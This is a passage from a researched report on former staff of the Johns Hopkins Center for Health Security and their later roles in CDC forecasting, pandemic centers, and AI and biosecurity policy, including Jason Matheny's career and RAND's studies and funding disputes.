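George told a Business Group on Health podcast in about mid-2024 that the forecasting center's staff had grown from five to about 80. Reporters covering the launch had written of about 100 scientists. By the time of the podcast, the center had written four reports on the 2022 mpox outbreak and sent more than 40 states and other jurisdictions forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions that used virus levels in sewage.

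George's best example was a measles outbreak in Chicago in the spring of 2024. At the city's request, CDC modelers compared a rapid vaccination campaign with slower measures and projected hundreds fewer cases under the rapid campaign. Local officials used the result to persuade political leaders to act quickly, and the city soon had the outbreak under control. Nobody can check the number of cases avoided, because the slower response never happened, and George was describing his own agency's work. He said the modeling was only part of what persuaded the city.

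The forecasting center was still publishing in October 2026, when it updated CDC's *Current Epidemic Trends (Based on Rt)* (2024). The page estimates whether COVID-19, flu and RSV (another respiratory virus) are growing or shrinking nationally, by state and by groups of counties. Like the rate in dispute over Dark Winter, Rt is the number of new infections per case, but it reflects current immunity and behavior. An outbreak grows when Rt is above one.

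Early that month the CDC also launched a public website that estimates the growth of the same three viruses, according to Halliburton (2026), in *CDC launches new respiratory virus tracker to predict local outbreaks*. WSB-TV's *The CDC says it can now predict flu surges earlier than ever* (2026) says the site can predict flu peaks up to three weeks ahead, and that the agency's director, Erica Schwartz, planned interviews to promote it. The forecasting center probably contributed to the site, since it does similar work.

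Its standing therefore looks reasonably good, at least as a source of forecasts the CDC wants to advertise. It moved from emergency money to a regular appropriation in fiscal 2023, which addressed one of the concerns raised in the 2020 report. The figure of 80 staff predates the 2025 cuts to federal health agencies and may well be too high now.

### Rivers's return and the 2023 award

Rivers has returned to Johns Hopkins, where she directs the Center for Outbreak Response Innovation, which works on tools and methods for outbreak response. The CDC's forecasting center funds it through a cooperative agreement, a grant in which the agency stays closely involved in the work.

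The $23.5 million award of 2023 was part of a new national network called Insight Net, for which the CDC invited applications and chose 13 institutions. Rivers had left the agency by then, and became director of the Johns Hopkins part of the network, according to Gavi's *The Elusive Goal of Nationwide Disease Prediction*. The network is meant to bring university modelers and health departments together before an emergency, much as the 2019 paper had recommended.

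Kelly, the forecasting center's founding deputy director, later joined Rivers's group as chief of staff. The group also includes Crystal Watson, who joined the Center in 2004, managed a terrorism risk assessment program at Homeland Security in 2012–13, in the directorate O'Toole then led, and later returned to the Center.

Rivers now seems less worried about detecting outbreaks than about responding to them. In Harvard ALI Social Impact Review's *Rethinking Preparedness in an Age of Emerging Public Health Threats*, she says she feels "pretty good" about detection. She thinks the usual bottleneck is finding enough people and resources to respond, and she describes the public health workforce as exhausted and short of secure funding. Freeman had drawn much the same lesson from Omicron.

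### Nuzzo and the Global Health Security Index

Nuzzo was a senior scholar at the Center, where she directed the Outbreak Observatory, a project that records how governments handle outbreaks. During COVID-19 she was lead epidemiologist for a Johns Hopkins project on testing data. She also co-led the development of the Global Health Security Index, her best-known and most disputed work at the Center. The Center produced the index with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit focused on nuclear and biological dangers, and the Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company.

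The first edition of the Global Health Security Index, in October 2019, gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics, and for their health systems, compliance with international norms, and political and social risks. Researchers answered 140 questions about each country, mostly from public documents. The average score was 40.2, and the Global Health Security Index concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States scored highest, with 83.5.

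In February 2020, President Trump cited the ranking at a White House briefing as evidence that the United States was ready. By the end of the year, about 350,000 Americans had died of COVID-19, more than the reported toll in any other country. Critics asked what the index measured if the top-ranked country could do so badly. Some early studies found that higher-scoring countries had, if anything, more reported deaths.

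Nuzzo and her co-authors replied in 2020 that the index measured what a country had available but could not predict whether its leaders would use it. They also noted that the index had given the United States the lowest possible score for public confidence in government and ranked it 175th for access to health care.

The reply is fair, but it concedes a lot. An overall score lets excellent laboratories offset poor access to care, which may not be possible in an epidemic. And if leadership matters as much as the authors say, a ranking of capacities was always likely to mislead people who read only the overall score.

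The early studies were flawed because countries with good laboratories find more of their COVID-19 deaths and rich countries tend to have older populations. In 2023 Nuzzo and colleagues compared countries' scores on the index with excess deaths (deaths above the normal number), adjusted for age. Higher-scoring countries then did better on average, though the United States still did much worse than its score would suggest. This seems a fairer test of the index than using reported deaths, although Nuzzo and her colleagues had a stake in the result.

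In June 2020, Nuzzo said that the public health risks of not protesting against racism exceeded the harms of the virus. Commentators accused her and other experts of relaxing their advice on crowds for a cause they supported.

### The Pandemic Center at Brown

Ashish Jha, then dean of Brown's School of Public Health, invited Nuzzo to create the Pandemic Center in 2022, according to Ocean State Stories' *Brown’s Pandemic Center tracks infectious disease outbreaks in U.S. and abroad*. Its mission, which covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, is close to that of the Johns Hopkins center. Some of the work is also similar. The Outbreak Observatory is now at Brown, and the Pandemic Center has a project called the Africa Health Security Index.

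Those who joined Nuzzo at the Pandemic Center include senior advisers Beth Cameron, who had worked on the global index at the Nuclear Threat Initiative and led the White House's pandemic team, and Wilmot James, a former member of South Africa's parliament. Neither came from the Johns Hopkins Center.

Its most visible product is the Tracking Report, a free weekly newsletter that had nearly 13,000 subscribers in August 2026. Analysts collect case counts from state health departments and the CDC, add sewage data and explain the trends. They often get data directly from the states because, Nuzzo says, the CDC stopped updating some of its figures during government shutdowns. The August 20 issue reported 168 new measles cases in a week and 2,961 for the year, the most in any year since 1991.

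Cameron and James lead a program to reduce biological threats in Africa, and in September 2026 the Pandemic Center announced the program's first seven fellows. Brown Pandemic Center's *Backed by an Award from the Andrew Carnegie Foundation* (2026) describes paid, year-long placements at six organizations, including the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention and the United Nations office that supports the treaty banning biological weapons. One fellow, a Nigerian infectious disease researcher, will work on safeguards for made-to-order DNA. Another, the engineer who manages high-containment laboratories at Congo's national biomedical institute, will join CEPI, an international group that funds vaccine development. The placements are a bigger commitment than the Center's own part-time fellowship.

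A grant from the British foundation Wellcome, announced in October, will pay for research in Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Vietnam on how governments share climate and health data to anticipate outbreaks. Nuzzo said in the Brown Pandemic Center's *Global Charitable Foundation Wellcome Awards Grant to Pandemic Center* (2026) that more data do not necessarily lead to "earlier or effective action."

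The Pandemic Center also has a project on how African countries might govern mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things. The proteins in all known organisms, for example, are made almost entirely of "left-handed" amino acids, and a mirror bacterium would use right-handed ones. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect such a bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't infect it. Nobody is known to have made one, and the main argument for working on the rules now is that there is still time to agree on limits before laboratories can.

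## Jason Matheny and the route into AI policy

Jason Matheny has held more senior posts in AI policy than anyone else known to have worked with the Center. He directed IARPA (the US intelligence community's research agency), founded a think tank at Georgetown University, led technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and became president of RAND in July 2022. He seems to have worked at the Center only as a consultant, so his tie to it is looser than O'Toole's or Borio's.

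### A consultant at the Center

Matheny's official biographies, such as U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography*, list the Center for Biosecurity among his early employers but give no dates or job title. The curriculum vitae at the back of his doctoral thesis, *The Economics of Pharmaceutical Development* (Matheny, 2013), lists him as a consultant there, in Baltimore, from 2006 to 2009. During those years he also consulted for the World Bank and a Johns Hopkins laboratory, began a doctorate and was a visiting scholar at Oxford, so his work at the Center was probably part-time.

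Consultants are usually outside contractors, and the CV doesn't show that the Center employed him, so a strict list of former staff would leave him off. But he worked closely with the staff, writing nine papers with them between 2007 and 2009 and serving as an associate editor of the Center's journal, then called *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*.

Most of those papers were about how to get medical countermeasures made. A company that develops a smallpox drug can sell it only to governments, and perhaps to only one of them, so few companies try. In *Incentives for biodefense countermeasure development*, Matheny, Mair and colleagues (2007) recommended that Congress give the health department enough money to make countermeasures about as profitable as commercial drugs. They also recommended giving companies that developed a countermeasure a voucher for faster FDA review of another drug, which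 they could use or sell. Finally, they wanted an expert body to evaluate the idea of a "Virtual Pharma", in which the government would hire separate firms for research, development and production.

Congress created vouchers for countermeasures in 2016. The paper may have helped, but other economists had proposed vouchers for neglected diseases in 2006, and Congress adopted them for tropical diseases the month the paper came out.

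Matheny returned to the subject in his thesis. His co-authors included two from the 2007 paper, Michael Mair and Bradley Smith, who by then worked at the FDA and in Homeland Security's science directorate. They looked at BARDA, a federal office that pays for clinical trials of countermeasures. Gronvall had reviewed the 2006 law that created it in *Biodefense countermeasures*, while at the Center. Matheny and his co-authors found 32 products in development that might meet the government's eight requirements for drugs and vaccines against infectious threats, and asked how likely each requirement was to be met by at least one approved product.

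If each product has a probability *p* of approval and products fail independently, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. In the historical averages that Matheny cites, 83 percent of products pass the first phase of trials, 56 percent the second and 65 percent the third, so a product entering trials has about a 30 percent chance of approval. With two such products, the chance of at least one approval is 51 percent; with four it is 76 percent, and with eight it is 94 percent. Each extra product costs about as much as the one before but raises the chance by less.

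For the actual pipeline, the chance ranged from 90 percent for an anthrax vaccine to zero for one type of antibiotic, which had no candidates. Developing all 32 products would cost $4.2 billion over ten years. Bringing every requirement up to 90 percent would take 64 more candidates and $9.8 billion in all. These figures are probably optimistic because the formula doesn't account for the fact that products aimed at the same disease can fail for the same reason.

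In the thesis, Matheny suggested smaller trials as one way to save money. Cutting the size of a mid-stage drug trial by a quarter would save $12 million but lower the chance of detecting a side effect by 8 percentage points. He thought the tradeoff might be worthwhile for products meant only for emergencies, when the alternative could be no product at all.

Matheny was interested in catastrophes independently of the Center. He published his own paper, "Reducing the risk of human extinction," in 2007, and he had been writing about utilitarian ethics since before he arrived. The Center gave him colleagues, a practical problem in biodefense, and probably some standing in Washington, but it's hard to say how much any of this helped him get his next job.

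### Forecasting and DNA screening at IARPA

Matheny joined IARPA in 2009 as a program manager. He became its director in 2015, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jason Matheny*. IARPA pays outside researchers to work on problems that intelligence agencies can't solve. A program manager picks a problem, decides how to measure success, and can drop teams that fall behind. The director decides which programs to start.

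Matheny's best-known program was a forecasting tournament that began in 2011. Five research teams recruited people to put probabilities on questions with clear answers, such as whether a leader would leave office by a certain date. IARPA scored the forecasts by the square of the error. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. After two years IARPA kept only one team, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. Their team had found that some volunteers were consistently better than others and that combining their forecasts improved accuracy further.

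The program closest to the Center's subject was Fun GCAT, which IARPA started while Matheny was director. Companies that make DNA to order compare the sequences customers request with those of known dangerous organisms. A similar sequence is not necessarily dangerous, because harmless organisms share many genes with dangerous ones. Fun GCAT funded software to estimate what a sequence does and how much of a threat it poses.

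Matheny was already involved in AI policy by then. He co-led the national AI research plan that the White House released in 2016 and sat on its Select Committee on AI from 2018, according to CSET's *Jason Matheny*.

### Georgetown and the White House

Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown, in 2019. As director, he chose its subjects and hired its staff, and its funding was unusually secure. Open Philanthropy gave it $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost its whole budget, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). That is about twice what the Center for Health Security received from the same funder in its four large grants.

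Congress also appointed him in 2018 to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body. The commission's final report in March 2021 urged the government to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

That same month Matheny moved to the White House, where he held three titles across the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. He had some say over policy and, perhaps more important, over who worked on it. He brought in Ben Buchanan, a colleague from CSET, under a law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Buchanan later helped design the restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. The first broad set came in October 2022, four months after Matheny left, so his own part in them is unclear.

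The Washington Examiner presents the hire as a possible conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder and Open Philanthropy's main funder, invested in the AI company Anthropic in early 2021, and Anthropic later supported the chip controls. Buchanan replied that he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Georgetown kept paying his salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so the donors weren't funding his White House work. He did, however, have a donor-funded job to return to. The newspaper notes that donors often support people who already agree with them, which seems the more likely explanation.

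### RAND's studies of AI and biological attacks

Matheny was still RAND's chief executive in April 2026. When he discussed his first year there with Schneider in the interview *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, RAND had nearly 2,000 employees and more than $350 million in annual revenue. Most of that money pays for research on questions set by sponsors. Matheny said that a sponsor "owns the question" but RAND owns the results, and that about a third of the time its researchers persuade the sponsor to ask a better question. Foundation money lets researchers choose their own subjects.

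One of those subjects was whether chatbots would help someone plan a biological attack. RAND's early test was a kind of war game. Matheny considers war games among the most valuable things RAND does, and they have much in common with the Center's tabletop exercises. Small teams played attackers in one of four fictional scenarios. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Each participant had up to 80 hours over seven weeks, and experts then judged whether the plans could work.

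Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest published the results in January 2024. They found no statistically significant difference between plans made with a chatbot and plans made without one. Both kinds of plan were generally unworkable, and the chatbots' worrying answers mostly repeated information already online.

The result was somewhat reassuring about the chatbots of 2023, but the test had only about a dozen teams and could have missed a small or moderate effect. It also measured only planning and left out the laboratory work an attacker would have to do.

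RAND's next major paper on the question reached a more worrying conclusion. In 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that AI companies' safety tests were underestimating the danger. The companies had assumed that making a biological weapon depends on hands-on skill that nobody can put into words. Brent and McKelvey thought that much of this skill could be written down, and they judged that three leading models from 2024 could already give useful guidance to people without specialist training. They assessed the models' answers but didn't test whether novices could act on them. The two studies are compatible, since a model could give sound advice that its users fail to carry out.

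Also in 2025, RAND's European arm and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated AI tools that biologists use to design or analyze molecules. Most of the tools they considered easiest to misuse were openly available, which makes it hard for developers to add safeguards later.

Much stronger models have replaced the ones studied in all of this work. A finding of no difference in 2023 is therefore poor evidence about the models of 2026, and the 2025 warning probably applies more strongly to them.

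### The dispute over the 2023 order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that drew RAND into a political fight. Section 4 required companies to tell the government when they trained very powerful models and to share the results of safety tests. The general threshold was 10^26 computing operations, but it was 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Section 4 also called for a framework for screening DNA orders, the problem Fun GCAT had worked on.

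Six weeks later Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, raised this in a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published the following September. He wrote that RAND had played an "outsized role" and that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who ran RAND's technology and security center, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. He argued that the order would protect established AI companies and that RAND had ties to them through its funding and through Matheny, who he said was a trustee of Anthropic.

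Some of this was wrong or out of date. Matheny had been one of five members of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, but he stepped down in December 2023, nine months before the letter, to avoid conflicts of interest. Cruz also called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of the AI companies. It was a separate grantmaker, although its main donor owned a stake in Anthropic. The rest of the letter accused RAND of helping the government censor social media. It concerned research contracts on disinformation that had little to do with the order.

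The point about the six recommendations is stronger, but a match can't show who influenced whom. If RAND was already advising the White House in September, Alstott may have been recommending measures that officials had decided to adopt.

A RAND spokesperson told Fox News (*Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*) that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, and that RAND's researchers supplied technical expertise and analysis when policymakers asked for it. An earlier statement, which Cruz cites, described RAND's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. That is hard to reconcile with Politico's account of substantial drafts, and only the drafts would settle the question. Outside experts often suggest text for executive orders, so the practice is less unusual than Cruz implied, but disclosing it at the time would have helped RAND.

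Open Philanthropy made at least five gifts to RAND between 2023 and 2025, all for Matheny to spend at his discretion.

| Date | Amount | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
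| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, a center on China and a research fund |

These gifts total $27 million. When it announced the first, Open Philanthropy said it was impressed by Matheny's work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. The second and largest came in the same month as the order (Open Philanthropy, *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, 2023). Open Philanthropy (2024) repeated the praise with the third. *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025), from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, lists the last.

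The $16 million given in 2023 was less than 5 percent of RAND's annual revenue, so RAND didn't depend on it, though its AI policy work may well have. The funder also files these gifts under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence," so it had a view of the subject before the research began. That doesn't make the findings wrong. The 2024 chatbot study, for example, reached a result that was inconvenient for people warning about those risks.

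Critics have also objected to the people Matheny hires. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members rank AI among the greatest dangers. In a 2017 talk to its supporters, Matheny said government jobs were "low-hanging fruit" and that even fairly junior staff could have great influence. An unnamed former defense official cited by Fox News accused him of having since placed people in government and think tanks who share his fears about AI. Some RAND employees have accused the organization of pushing the movement's agenda, according to The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*.

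RAND's spokesperson answered that Matheny values a wide range of views and wants to encourage talented young people to enter public service. Matheny has made hiring a priority. He told Schneider that "personnel is policy" while advertising a RAND fellowship that lets people choose how they spend about 80 percent of their time. Think tanks commonly recruit people for government, and the Center does too. The complaint is stronger when one donor funds much of the recruiting on a subject, because officials may then hear the same view from several institutions that seem independent.

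President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Klare (2026) recounts in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* that Trump soon signed another order telling officials to end his predecessor's measures on advanced AI. In May 2025, Trump told officials to revise or replace the framework for screening DNA orders.

By May 2026 the administration was close to adopting many of the policies it had opposed, Goldman (2026) reports in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. In June, Trump signed an order on AI security and a national security memorandum that Klare considers more cautious. RAND had offered to help the new administration and said its work covered AI evaluations and biosecurity. But government testing of powerful models had many supporters by then, and there is no good evidence that RAND caused the change in policy.

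### Few others, and one joint role

It is hard to find anyone else who clearly worked for the Center and then left for a post on AI-enabled biological risk in government, at an AI company or at a research institute. The main reason is probably that the Center began its AI work only in 2023, so the people who do that work have had little time to leave. Junior staff are also easy to miss because their moves seldom make the news.

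The Center may influence AI companies and laboratories more through current staff than through former staff. Jassi Pannu, a physician and senior scholar at the Center, leads research on AI and biosecurity, including ways to test the safety of AI models trained on biological data. She was the lead author of a 2025 paper on which abilities of such models should cause the most concern. She has also advised Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for the leading AI developers.

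Biohub's *Jassi Pannu* lists her as "Director." Biohub is a research organization, funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, that builds AI models of biology. The title could mean that she sits on its board or runs one of its programs, and Biohub doesn't say which. Her biography there covers only her work elsewhere, which would suit a board member better than a full-time manager. She still has her post at the Center, so she doesn't count as former staff.

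A joint role like hers could be more useful to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security than a departure. Someone inside an organization that builds biological models can learn what safeguards are practical and argue for them before a release. The role could also create a conflict of interest. In early 2026 the Center published two papers on how to govern the biological data that AI systems learn from, and any such rules would affect Biohub. How much that matters depends on what her title involves and whether Biohub pays her.
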